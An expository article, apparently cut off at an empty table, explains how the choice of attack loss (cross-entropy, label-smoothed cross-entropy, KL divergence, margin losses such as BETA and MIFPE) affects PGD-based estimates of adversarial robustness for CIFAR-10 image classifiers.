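# How the attack loss changes measured adversarial robustness: PGD with cross-entropy, label-smoothed and KL-divergence losses

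## Robust accuracy and the PGD attack

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a classifier stays correct when someone deliberately makes small changes to its input. The subject grew out of image recognition, where Christian Szegedy and colleagues observed that neural networks with high test accuracy are very vulnerable to small, carefully chosen changes to the picture (recounted in Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020, *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*). Researchers can't try every possible change, so they measure robustness by attacking the classifier and counting the inputs it still classifies correctly. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which alters the picture step by step to raise a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse.

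The attacker can choose which loss PGD maximizes. The usual choice is cross-entropy with the correct label. The attacker can also use cross-entropy with a smoothed label, or the KL divergence between the network's predictions on the clean and perturbed images. The same network can appear more or less robust depending on the loss.

### Logits, adversarial examples and the budget

A classifier for $K$ classes turns an input $x$ into $K$ raw scores, the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$, and predicts the class with the largest one. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities that sum to one:

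$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

For instance, logits of 4, 2 and 1 become probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The exponential preserves the order of the scores, so the logits and the probabilities give the same prediction.

Most of the numbers in this field come from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes with a test set of 10,000. Each picture has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers, and researchers usually scale them to run from 0 to 1. An adversarial example for a picture $x$ with correct class $y$ is a nearby picture $x+\delta$ that the classifier gets wrong:

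$$\arg\max_k z_k(x+\delta)\neq y,\qquad \|\delta\|\le\epsilon,\qquad x+\delta\in[0,1]^d$$

Here $d$ is the number of pixel values and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The last condition keeps the result a valid image. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training*, include it in their definition of the allowed set, which we call $\Delta$.

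The changes a budget permits depend on the norm used to measure the perturbation $\delta$. The $\ell_\infty$ norm, $\max_i|\delta_i|$, is the largest change to any single value, while the $\ell_2$ norm, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, is the Euclidean length. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021), the paper behind a public benchmark of robust models, sets the budget for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$ and 0.5 in $\ell_2$. The $\ell_\infty$ budget lets the attacker change all 3,072 values at once, each by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image, or about 3% of the range. The $\ell_2$ budget is shared across the values, so it is enough to change one value by half the range or every value by about 2.3 steps.

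A perturbation budget is only meaningful if it is too small to erase an image's true class. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.7. With pixels scaled to [0, 1], any budget above 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can tell them apart. The 70% therefore reflected the weakness of the attack, which took a single gradient step, and was not evidence that the network was robust.

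### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that the classifier gets right under every perturbation in the budget:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\Big\{\arg\max_k z_k(x_i+\delta)=y_i\ \text{ for all }\ \delta\in\Delta\Big\}$$

The perturbation budget includes $\delta=0$, so any image the classifier gets wrong without an attack also counts as an error in robust accuracy. Robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed clean accuracy.

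Computing robust accuracy exactly is infeasible for networks of useful size. Even if pixel values can change only in whole brightness steps, a budget of 8/255 allows up to 17 settings for each of a test image's 3,072 values, or roughly $10^{3780}$ candidate images. A clever algorithm might skip nearly all of them, but Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known algorithm has a running time that stays manageable in the worst case as the problem grows.

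Researchers estimate robust accuracy by attacking the classifier. If an attack finds a perturbation that fools the classifier, the image is not robust, and one pass through the network confirms this. If the attack finds nothing, the image may be robust, or the attack may have missed an adversarial example. Counting every unbroken image as robust therefore gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) reports its results as upper bounds, where a smaller value means a stronger attack. The *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* warns that high accuracy on a benchmark might reflect either a robust model or a weaker implementation of the attack.

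One CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues kept 56.1% accuracy under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. All three figures are correct upper bounds on the network's robust accuracy, but only the last is worth quoting because it is the tightest. Several attacks can also be combined into one bound by counting an image as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack. AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that now serves as the usual minimum test, measures robust accuracy this way.

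Certification methods give a lower bound on robust accuracy by proving, for some images, that no perturbation in the budget can change the network's prediction. This bound is usually far below the true value, but it can be close. One small network on the RobustBench leaderboard, built for verification, has 32.24% proven robust accuracy and 32.64% accuracy under attack, so the true value lies between the two. That network classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly. For the large networks that people want to use, generally only the attack figure is available.

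### Why a loss stands in for the error

The attacker wants to maximise the 0–1 loss, which is 1 if the classifier errs and 0 if it does not. As the picture changes, this loss stays constant except where it jumps between 0 and 1. Its gradient is zero away from the jumps and undefined at them, so an attacker starting from a correctly classified picture cannot use it to find the nearest jump. Attackers therefore maximise a differentiable function instead, called the attack loss. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes it as a surrogate, chosen so that increasing it should move the picture out of its correct class. Standard PGD uses the cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, which grows as the probability of the correct class shrinks.

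A higher cross-entropy does not always mean a wrong answer. With ten classes, the classifier is certain to be right if the correct class has a probability above 1/2 and certain to be wrong if it is below 1/10. Between those values, the answer depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. Suppose one perturbed picture leaves the correct class at 0.20 and divides the rest evenly among the other nine, at about 0.09 each. The classifier is still right, with a cross-entropy of 1.61. Another picture leaves the correct class at 0.45 and gives a single rival 0.55, so the classifier is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.80. An attack that maximises cross-entropy ranks the first picture higher, although only the second is an adversarial example.

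How often this matters on real networks has to be measured, but Croce and Hein identified the cross-entropy loss as one of two reasons PGD overestimates robustness, along with the fixed step size.

### PGD step by step

Write $L$ for the attack loss. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, PGD repeats the update

$$\delta^{(t+1)}=\Pi_{\Delta}\Big(\delta^{(t)}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}L(x+\delta^{(t)},y)\big)\Big)$$

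where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_\Delta$ is projection back into the allowed set. (The method climbs, despite its name; it is gradient descent on the negative of the loss.)

PGD starts from the clean image or, more often, from a random point within the perturbation budget. It then uses backpropagation to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, while the model's weights stay fixed.

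The step uses only the sign of each value's gradient. If no value may move by more than $\alpha$ in one step, moving every value by the full $\alpha$ in the direction of its gradient raises a locally linear loss the most. The size of the gradient therefore does not matter unless it is exactly zero, in which case the value does not move. For an $\ell_2$ budget, the corresponding step divides the gradient by its length (Dong, Su and Zhu, 2020, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*).

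A step can take the perturbation outside the budget, so PGD projects it back. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, projection clips the change in each pixel to $[-\epsilon, \epsilon]$ and the pixel value to $[0, 1]$. For an $\ell_2$ budget, it scales any perturbation longer than $\epsilon$ down to length $\epsilon$.

PGD then repeats the cycle. The seven-step attack of Mądry and colleagues uses steps of 2/255 against a budget of 8/255, which is enough to move from the centre of the allowed region to its edge and still change direction. Gowal and colleagues train with ten steps of the same size. More steps help until the loss levels off. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size this happens within a few iterations, and they warn against judging an attack's strength by its step count.

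The other way to use more computation is to restart the attack from new random points and count an image as misclassified if any run succeeds. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues measured a robust network's accuracy under attack at 93.2% with 40 steps and one start. Accuracy fell to 91.8% with 100 steps and one start, 90.4% with 40 steps and 20 starts, and 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 starts.

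The same authors also ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The final cross-entropy values clustered tightly, with no outliers, so they conjectured that no gradient-based attack would find significantly better maxima than PGD does. The clustering is evidence that further restarts soon stop finding much higher cross-entropy. However, the classifier can misclassify a point with lower cross-entropy while correctly classifying one with higher cross-entropy.

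### Three ways to train

Standard training chooses the weights $\theta$ that make the average cross-entropy on unaltered pictures small:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big]$$

Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, puts the attack inside the objective:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\,-\log p_y(x+\delta)\Big]$$

Adversarial training runs PGD on each batch of images against the current network, then updates the weights on the perturbed images as if they were ordinary data. *Exploring Model Robustness with Adaptive Networks and Improved Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that this takes about seven times as much computation as standard training when PGD uses seven steps.

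Training with too few attack steps can leave a network defenseless against a stronger attack. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network only on one-step perturbations, it scored 95.1% under the one-step attack, higher than its 90.3% on clean images, but 0.0% under seven-step PGD. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) discusses this collapse under its usual name, catastrophic overfitting. Work on adversarial training that uses less compute still has to guard against it.

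Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from a decomposition. Robust error is the sum of natural error (pictures the classifier gets wrong anyway) and boundary error (pictures it gets right but which lie within $\epsilon$ of its decision boundary). Their method, TRADES, gives each part its own term:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[-\log p_y(x)+\beta\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

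The KL divergence, $\sum_k p_k(x)\log\frac{p_k(x)}{p_k(x+\delta)}$, is zero when the two predictions agree and positive otherwise. Zhang and colleagues write the second term of the TRADES loss with a general loss and allow its two arguments in either order, while Gowal and colleagues write it as a KL divergence with the perturbed prediction first. The correct label appears only in the first term, so the attack inside TRADES is designed to change the prediction whether or not it was correct. At the clean image the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, so the inner search starts from a tiny random displacement.

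The weight $\beta$, which is $1/\lambda$ in the paper's notation, controls the trade-off between the two kinds of error. On a mid-sized network, increasing it from 0.1 to 5 raised accuracy under PGD from 26.5% to 50.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%.

### Where the choice of attack starts to matter

On networks with standard training, PGD with cross-entropy already breaks nearly every image at a budget of 8/255, so another loss can do visibly worse but not visibly better. Twenty steps of PGD cut the accuracy of the two such networks that Mądry and colleagues tested from 92.7% to 0.8% and from 95.2% to 3.5%, and RobustBench lists its standard model at 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% under AutoAttack. Differences between attacks can show more clearly at smaller budgets. At 3/255, *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) reports accuracy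 of 10.7% for a standard CIFAR-10 model under PGD with one start, 8.6% with 100 starts, and 5.4% under the paper's own attack.

Attacks differ much more in strength on networks that resist them. Zhang and colleagues tried several on a TRADES network with 84.92% clean accuracy, at a budget of 0.031 (just under 8/255). Accuracy was 81.58% under an attack using L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, 61.38% under DeepFool, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, and 56.61% under twenty steps of PGD. Increasing PGD to a thousand steps lowered accuracy by only 0.18 points, to 56.43%, but RobustBench lists the same network at 53.08% under AutoAttack. A PGD result that barely changes with more steps can therefore still overstate robustness. Not all of the further 3.35-point drop is due to the loss, because AutoAttack also adapts its step size and includes a search that uses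 no gradients.

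## One gradient formula for the three losses

To see what the attack loss contributes on its own, it helps to write cross-entropy, label-smoothed cross-entropy and KL divergence in the same form. Each is a cross-entropy

$$H(t,p)=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}t_k\log p_k$$

between a target distribution $t$ and the network's prediction $p$ on the perturbed picture $x'=x+\delta$. The attacker fixes the target before the search begins, and PGD then changes the picture to drive the prediction away from it. The losses differ only in the target.

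### The targets

Standard PGD uses the one-hot label, which is 1 for the correct class $y$ and 0 for every other class, so the sum reduces to $-\log p_y$.

Label smoothing takes a share $a$ of the target and spreads it evenly over all $K$ classes, so the correct class has target $t_y=1-a+a/K$ and each wrong class has $t_i=a/K$. With ten classes and $a=0.1$, these targets are 0.91 and 0.01. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) proposed smoothed labels for training, to stop a network from becoming overconfident. An attacker can use the same formula but maximises the loss instead of minimising it.

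The KL divergence needs one line of algebra:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)=\sum_k p_k(x)\log p_k(x)\;-\;\sum_k p_k(x)\log p_k(x')$$

The first sum is the negative entropy of the clean prediction. It doesn't depend on $x'$, so it changes neither the gradient nor the location of the maximum. The remaining term is the cross-entropy with the clean prediction $p(x)$ as its target. Similarly, ordinary cross-entropy differs from the KL divergence from the label only by the label's entropy, which is constant, as *Lower Difficulty and Better Robustness* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2022) points out.

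Teymourian and colleagues write the attack inside TRADES with the clean prediction as the first argument of the KL divergence, as above. If the perturbed prediction came first, the entropy term would change with $x'$, and the loss would no longer be a cross-entropy against a fixed target.

The target $p(x)$ is constant only during an attack, when the weights are fixed and only $x'$ changes. When TRADES updates the network's weights, its predictions on both $x$ and $x'$ change, so *$\ell_\infty$-Robustness and Beyond* (2021) splits the training gradient into two terms, each of which holds one prediction fixed.

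### From logits to class weights

The softmax gives $\log p_k=z_k-\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Because the target sums to one, the loss becomes

$$H(t,p)=\log\sum_j e^{z_j}-\sum_k t_k z_k$$

Differentiating the first term gives the softmax probability again, and the second term gives the target:

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_k}=p_k-t_k$$

This formula is a standard result in training. *LK Losses* (2026) derives it for the KL divergence by differentiating the softmax directly. The formula requires the target to sum to one. For other targets, *Sparse Logit Sampling* (2025) shows that the sum of the target's entries multiplies $p_k$.

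PGD needs the gradient with respect to the pixels, which the chain rule gives as $\sum_k (p_k-t_k)\nabla_{x'} z_k$. Prediction and target both sum to one, so the differences $p_k-t_k$ sum to zero, and the term for the correct class must equal minus the sum of the others. Substituting that in leaves a sum over wrong classes only:

$$\nabla_{x'}H=\sum_{i\neq y}(p_i-t_i)\,\nabla_{x'}(z_i-z_y)$$

The difference $z_i-z_y$ is the logit of wrong class $i$ minus the logit of the correct class, so it is negative when the correct class has the higher logit. Its gradient with respect to the pixels is the direction that increases this difference fastest. This gradient depends only on the network and the image, and the choice of loss affects only the weight $p_i-t_i$ given to each wrong class.

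| Attack loss | Target for the correct class | Target for wrong class $i$ | Weight on wrong class $i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | $1$ | $0$ | $p_i(x')$ |
| Label-smoothed cross-entropy | $1-a+a/K$ | $a/K$ | $p_i(x')-a/K$ |
| KL divergence | $p_y(x)$ | $p_i(x)$ | $p_i(x')-p_i(x)$ |

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, derive the weights for the first two losses differently. They write each loss in terms of the gaps $z_y-z_i$ and differentiate with respect to one gap, which gives the same weights with the sign reversed.

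A positive weight on a wrong class moves the image towards that class, and a negative weight moves it away. The weights are always positive for cross-entropy but can be negative for the other two losses. PGD's step doesn't depend on the overall size of the gradient, so only the signs and relative sizes of the weights affect it.

### Two examples

The first example has ten classes and two possible predictions, with the correct class listed first:

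- a confident prediction, with 0.97 on the correct class, 0.02 on one rival and 0.00125 on each of the other eight;
- a hesitant prediction, with 0.60 on the correct class, 0.25 on one rival and 0.01875 on each of the other eight.

For cross-entropy, the weights are simply the wrong-class probabilities.

| Prediction | Cross-entropy | Weight on the main rival | Weight on each other rival | Total weight | Main rival's share |
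|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00125 | 0.03 | 67% |
| Hesitant | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.01875 | 0.40 | 63% |

The total weight is thirteen times larger for the hesitant prediction, but the proportions are nearly the same. If the network's own gradients were the same in both cases, PGD would take almost the same step. In both, the main rival gets most of the weight and the eight others together get about a third of it, which they may spend pulling in quite different directions. (At much higher confidence the weights can become too small for the computer's arithmetic, and the gradient vanishes.)

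The second example has two classes and a linear model. Let $m=z_y-z_{\text{wrong}}$ be the margin by which the correct class leads, and let the attacker control one number $d$ between $-1$ and $1$, the share of the budget spent in a given direction:

$$m=m_0-s\,d,\qquad m_0=4,\quad s=6$$

The clean picture, at $d=0$, has a margin of 4 and a 98.2% probability for the correct class. The classifier errs once $d$ exceeds 2/3, and at $d=1$ the margin is $-2$. Cross-entropy here is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, with slope

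$$\frac{\partial}{\partial d}\log(1+e^{-m})=s\,p_{\text{wrong}}=\frac{6}{1+e^{m}}$$

The slope of the cross-entropy loss is about 0.11 at the clean picture and positive everywhere, so PGD always moves towards the error. With steps of a quarter of the budget, PGD crosses the boundary on its third step from the clean picture and on its seventh from the worst start, $d=-1$.

With two classes, there is only one rival class and so only one direction to weight. Any positive weight gives the right step, so cross-entropy can be a poor objective only when there are three or more classes.

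### Why a higher loss need not be an error

A correctly classified picture can have a higher cross-entropy than a misclassified one. The misclassified picture from earlier, with 0.45 on the correct class and 0.55 on a single wrong class, has a cross-entropy of 0.80. A picture with 0.37 on the correct class and 0.07 on each of the nine others is classified correctly but has a cross-entropy of 0.99. Cross-entropy rises as the correct class loses probability, and nine wrong classes can together take more of that probability than a single wrong class that wins.

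This ranking makes an attack fail only if both predictions are within the budget and the search ends at the correct one. That can happen even in a linear model with one free number $d$. Suppose the prediction is correct at $d=1$ and wrong at $d=-1$, where each of the eight minor classes has probability 0.0001. At the clean image, $d=0$, the classifier gives the correct class 0.65 and the main rival 0.31. An exact search for the highest cross-entropy ends at $d=1$, where the classifier is right, and misses the error at $d=-1$.

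PGD from the clean picture does better than the exact search. The main rival has most of the weight there, so the gradient points towards $d=-1$ and the attack succeeds. From a random start far enough to the other side, PGD would climb to the wrong end. A mismatch at the maximum therefore doesn't always make PGD fail, because the result depends on where it starts.

### The argument of Robey and colleagues

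Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) make a general argument from this mismatch in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*. In training, cross-entropy is a sensible substitute for the 0–1 loss because, suitably scaled, it is an upper bound on that loss, so lowering it limits the number of errors. An attacker raises cross-entropy instead, and raising an upper bound doesn't guarantee that the 0–1 loss rises too. This explains, without any experiment, why known attacks overestimate robustness.

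The paper's first example compares two predictions. In one, the probabilities are nearly uniform and the correct class is barely ahead. In the other, the correct class and one rival each have a probability of about one half, and the rival is barely ahead. The first prediction's loss grows without limit as the number of classes grows, while the second's stays near $\log 2$. For a fixed number of classes $K$, the loss of a correctly classified image cannot exceed $\log K$ (2.30 for ten classes), because the winning class must have a probability of at least $1/K$. The loss can therefore be "arbitrarily large", as the paper puts it, only if the number of classes is unlimited.

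The second illustration is an attack on a linear classifier with two inputs and three classes. The logits are $(-x_2,\,-x_1,\,x_1)$, the picture is $(0,-1)$, the first class is correct, and the attacker has an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.8. At the clean picture, both wrong classes have a probability of 0.21. Class 2 contributes a gradient term along $(-1,1)$ and class 3 contributes one along $(1,1)$. Their weights are equal, so the horizontal parts cancel and the cross-entropy gradient points straight up. Following it leads to the displacement $(0,0.8)$, where the loss reaches its true maximum within the budget, 0.97. The logits there are 0.2, 0 and 0, so the classifier is still right. At the displacement $(0.57,0.57)$ the classifier is wrong, because the logit is 0.57 for class 3 and 0.43 for the correct class, but the loss is only 0.92.

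This counterexample is real, but it depends on the details of the setup. Errors fill about 5% of the allowed disc. If the budget were a square of the same half-width (an $\ell_\infty$ budget in two dimensions), cross-entropy would be highest at a corner such as $(0.8,0.8)$, which the classifier gets wrong. The round budget also seems to cause little trouble in practice, since Croce and Hein found only marginal differences between losses on networks trained for $\ell_2$ robustness.

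### How large the mismatch can be

A result by Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, puts a number on the worst case. Define the margin loss as the highest wrong-class logit minus the correct-class logit, so that it is positive exactly when the classifier errs, and define a soft version that adds up all the rivals in place of picking the highest:

$$M=\max_{i\neq y}z_i-z_y,\qquad S=\log\sum_{i\neq y}e^{z_i}-z_y$$

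Cross-entropy equals $\log(1+e^{S})$, so maximising it and maximising $S$ come to the same thing. Ding and colleagues prove that

$$S-\log(K-1)\;\le\;M\;\le\;S$$

and that the gradient of cross-entropy is the gradient of $S$ multiplied by $1-p_y$, the total weight in the ten-class example. With two classes, $S$ and $M$ are identical and the mismatch disappears. With ten they can differ by at most $\log 9$, or about 2.2. The prediction with 0.37 on the correct class and 0.07 on each rival is the extreme case, with $S=0.53$ and $M=-1.67$.

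Suppose an exact search finds the highest cross-entropy anywhere in the budget. With ten classes, the classifier is always right when the loss is below $\log 2$ (0.69) and always wrong when it is above $\log 10$ (2.30). The search can therefore miss an adversarial example only if the picture's highest cross-entropy lies between those values. In any example it misses, the top wrong class leads the correct class by at most 2.2 logits.

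How large 2.2 logits is depends on the network. It is small for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, for which Fu and colleagues report logits from roughly −5 to 15. A network whose predictions stay low in confidence under attack has more images in the uncertain range. The limit also rises with the number of classes, reaching 6.9 logits for a thousand.

The bound covers only the error caused by the choice of objective. PGD on a deep network is not guaranteed to reach the maximum, and the bound does not limit the error that results when it stops short.

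### BETA, an attack on the margin

Robey and colleagues propose maximising the margin loss directly with an attack called BETA (best targeted attack). It runs a separate search for each wrong class $j$, raising $z_j-z_y$ and projecting back into the budget after every step, then keeps the perturbation with the largest $z_j-z_y$. Each search gives class $j$ weight 1 and every other wrong class weight 0, so the wrong classes can't cancel each other as they did in the three-class example.

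They prove that if the exact maximum of this margin objective is positive, the perturbation that attains it is an adversarial example, and if it is negative, no adversarial example exists. But the proof assumes that the search finds the maximum, and gradient steps on a deep network don't ensure that for either the margin or cross-entropy.

Earlier work had already attacked each wrong class separately. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) called this method MultiTargeted in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*. It reduced the accuracy of the public TRADES network to 53.07%, compared with 56.43% under 1,000 steps of ordinary PGD. The change of loss may not account for the whole gap, because searching separately for each class also gives the attack more attempts.

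Robey and colleagues' comparison of BETA with PGD also changes more than the loss. They trained seven small CIFAR-10 networks by different methods and attacked each with forty-step PGD and ten-step BETA at 8/255. At the checkpoints that did best in validation, all seven networks were 0.7 to 3.6 points less accurate under BETA than under PGD. But BETA runs nine ten-step searches, for a total of ninety gradient steps, compared with PGD's forty.

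BETA was stronger on only five of the seven final checkpoints. It left the network trained with PGD at 40.21% accuracy, while PGD lowered it to 39.45%, so an attack with a provably correct objective can still miss errors that an attack using cross-entropy finds.

BETA comes close to stronger attacks but does not beat them. On nine of the most robust networks on the RobustBench leaderboard, thirty steps of BETA differed from AutoAttack by 0.03 to 0.17 points and took about a fifth of the time. With the same thirty steps, AutoAttack's targeted component, which also targets one wrong class at a time with a margin-based loss, matched BETA on one network and was slightly stronger on the other eight.

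*Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) compared PGD with different losses from the same starting point. It found the margin loss the most reliable on average, but weaker than cross-entropy on some networks. This suggests that the mismatch isn't the only problem with loss-based attacks.

One likely reason is that the margin is harder to maximize. It uses only the highest-scoring wrong class, so its gradient can jump when a different wrong class becomes the highest. Ding and colleagues found it unstable in training and used cross-entropy instead, partly because the margin ignores the information in the other logits. BETA avoids the jumps by fixing the wrong class in each search, but it has to run a search for every wrong class. *Alternating Objectives* kept a single run and switched losses partway through. Switching between cross-entropy and a margin-based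 loss always gave a stronger attack than either loss alone.

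## PGD with cross-entropy

Cross-entropy is the default attack loss largely because it is also the training loss, so anyone who can train a network can attack it with nearly the same code. PGD also takes little compute, and Croce and Hein acknowledge that it performs well in many cases. In *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021) attacked 19 robust CIFAR-10 networks and found cross-entropy stronger than the margin loss on four of them.

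Cross-entropy is especially useful against randomized classifiers, whose prediction for the same image can change between runs. A perturbation that barely causes an error on one run may fail on the next. Maximising cross-entropy keeps lowering the probability of the correct class after the first error, which makes the error more likely to recur. In all nine of Croce and Hein's tests of randomized defences, cross-entropy gave the strongest single attack. It reduced one network's accuracy to 11.69%, compared with 15.88% for a margin-based loss and 79.32% for a search that uses no gradients.

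On other networks, cross-entropy can fail badly. Its gradient can vanish when the network is very confident, and maximizing it also raises the scores of wrong classes that have no chance of becoming the prediction.

### Saturation

The cross-entropy gradient weights each wrong class by its probability, so the weights add up to $1-p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class. As $p_y$ approaches 1, every weight approaches 0. A sign step doesn't depend on the size of the gradient, so this saturation harms PGD only because computer arithmetic has limited precision.

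Suppose the correct class has a single rival and leads it by $m$ logits. The rival's probability is then about $e^{-m}$.

| Lead in logits | Rival's probability | Effect in 32-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0067 | None worth noting |
| 10 | 0.000045 | Very small rounding error |
| 17 | $4.1\times10^{-8}$ | Correct-class probability rounds to exactly 1 |
| 104 | $6.8\times10^{-46}$ | Rival's probability becomes exactly 0 |

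The two limits are far apart because 32-bit arithmetic keeps only 24 binary digits of a number but stores its exponent separately. It rounds $1+e^{-m}$ to 1 once $e^{-m}$ falls below $2^{-24}$, at a lead of $24\ln 2\approx16.6$, but it can store $e^{-m}$ by itself down to $2^{-149}$, the smallest positive number available. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the corresponding underflow limit of 103.28. Some hardware replaces the smallest numbers with zero, which lowers this limit to about 87. In 16-bit arithmetic, underflow occurs at 16.6.

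When the lead is between about 17 and 103, the gradient is nonzero but wrong. Software normally computes the correct class's term as $p_y-1$, which is exactly 0 in this range, while the rival's term is still positive. PGD therefore raises the rival's logit without accounting for the change in the correct class's logit. Suppose brightening a pixel raises the rival's logit at a rate of 1 and the correct class's logit at a rate of 3. Brightening the pixel widens the lead, so the attack should darken it. But without the correct class's term, the gradient is positive and PGD brightens the pixel by a full step. Smaller errors appear below this range, where rounding can distort the correct class's term by about 1% at a lead of 12 and by about 20% at a lead of 15.

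When the lead exceeds the underflow limit, every weight is zero, so no pixel changes and PGD returns its starting point. The measured robust accuracy is then the accuracy on clean or randomly perturbed images. The pixel gradients can also be zero at smaller leads, because backpropagation multiplies the tiny weights by further factors and the products can underflow.

### The same decisions with rescaled logits

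Multiplying a network's logits by a positive constant changes its confidence but not its predictions. A network can therefore saturate the cross-entropy without being any more robust. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a CIFAR-10 network that Matan Atzmon and colleagues had trained for robustness. They divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and attacked each version with 100 steps of cross-entropy PGD, using 1,000 test images and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.031. All four versions classify every input the same way, so their true robust accuracy is identical.

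With the original logits, almost all gradient entries were exactly zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits restored the gradient and sharply lowered the measured accuracy. Croce and Hein show the results for the four divisors as a graph, but figures for the same network on the full test set indicate the size of the effect. The network classifies 81.30% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy was 78.94% under cross-entropy PGD with 100 steps and five restarts, but 40.22% under AutoAttack. In a separate comparison, Yu and colleagues measured 79.12% with ordinary cross-entropy and 40.15% with cross-entropy on logits rescaled at every step. Nearly all of the 39-point overestimate therefore came from the scale of the logits.

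The result was also 78.94% for step sizes of $\epsilon/10$, $\epsilon/4$ and $2\epsilon$, with and without momentum. A twentyfold change in step size normally shifts the result a little, but it has no effect if the gradient is zero, because the step is then zero too. Atzmon and colleagues had reported 43.17%, so the failure didn't inflate their claim, but it would have misled someone who tested their network with standard PGD alone.

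### Floating-point error and MIFPE

Yu and Xu (2023), in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-Point Errors*, argue more broadly that floating-point error is a fundamental reason why gradient-based attacks overestimate robustness. When a lead exceeds the underflow limit, the computed gradient is zero, a relative error of 100%. But Yu and Xu point out that many leads are well below this limit, so underflow can't explain every failure. They therefore include rounding error as a cause too.

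Their remedy, MIFPE (from "minimize the impact of floating-point errors"), rescales the logits before computing the cross-entropy:

$$L_{\text{MIFPE}}(z,y)=\mathrm{CE}\Big(\frac{T\,z}{\Delta},\,y\Big),\qquad \Delta=z_{(1)}-z_{(2)},\qquad T=1$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(2)}$ are the highest and second-highest logits, and the attack treats $\Delta$ as a constant when it computes the gradient. After rescaling, the highest logit exceeds the second-highest by exactly 1. The top class's probability therefore can't exceed $1/(1+e^{-1})\approx0.73$, so the loss can't saturate.

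Yu and Xu chose $T=1$ by experiment. The 2025 paper tries to derive the best value. Rank the classes by logit, with the correct class still first, and multiply all logits by $c=t/\Delta$. The cross-entropy gradient can then be written as

$$c\,(1-p_{(1)})\,\nabla\big(z_{(2)}-z_{(1)}\big)+c\,(1-p_{(1)}-p_{(2)})\,\nabla\big(z_{(3)}-z_{(2)}\big)+\dots$$

where the probabilities come from the rescaled logits. The leading term pushes the runner-up past the correct class. If $u$ is the largest possible rounding error ($2^{-23}$ in 32-bit arithmetic), the relative error in this term is at most

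$$\frac{u}{\big|c\,(1-p_{(1)})\,\nabla(z_{(2)}-z_{(1)})\big|}$$

The attacker can't change the network's own gradient, so the best scale is the one that maximizes $c(1-p_{(1)})$. This product is small when $c$ is small, and also when $c$ is large enough to saturate the softmax. It peaks in between, at a value $t^*$. With two classes, $t^*$ is about 1.28, and $T=1$ gives 97% of the maximum. With ten classes and nine tied rivals, $t^*$ is about 2.1. The right side of the paper's formula for $t^*$ also depends on $t$, so the exact value must be found numerically.

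The resulting loss, T-MIFPE, recalculates the scale at every step. It switches to a different rule once the image is misclassified, but this can't affect robust accuracy, because that image already counts as an error.

Yu and colleagues compared the losses using 100 steps of PGD with momentum and a shrinking step size. The networks they tested include two by Leslie Rice and colleagues, who studied overfitting in adversarial training. The table gives percent accuracy under $\ell_\infty$-bounded attacks, and its last column is the RobustBench figure that Yu and colleagues used for reference.

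| Network | Cross-entropy | MIFPE | T-MIFPE | RobustBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
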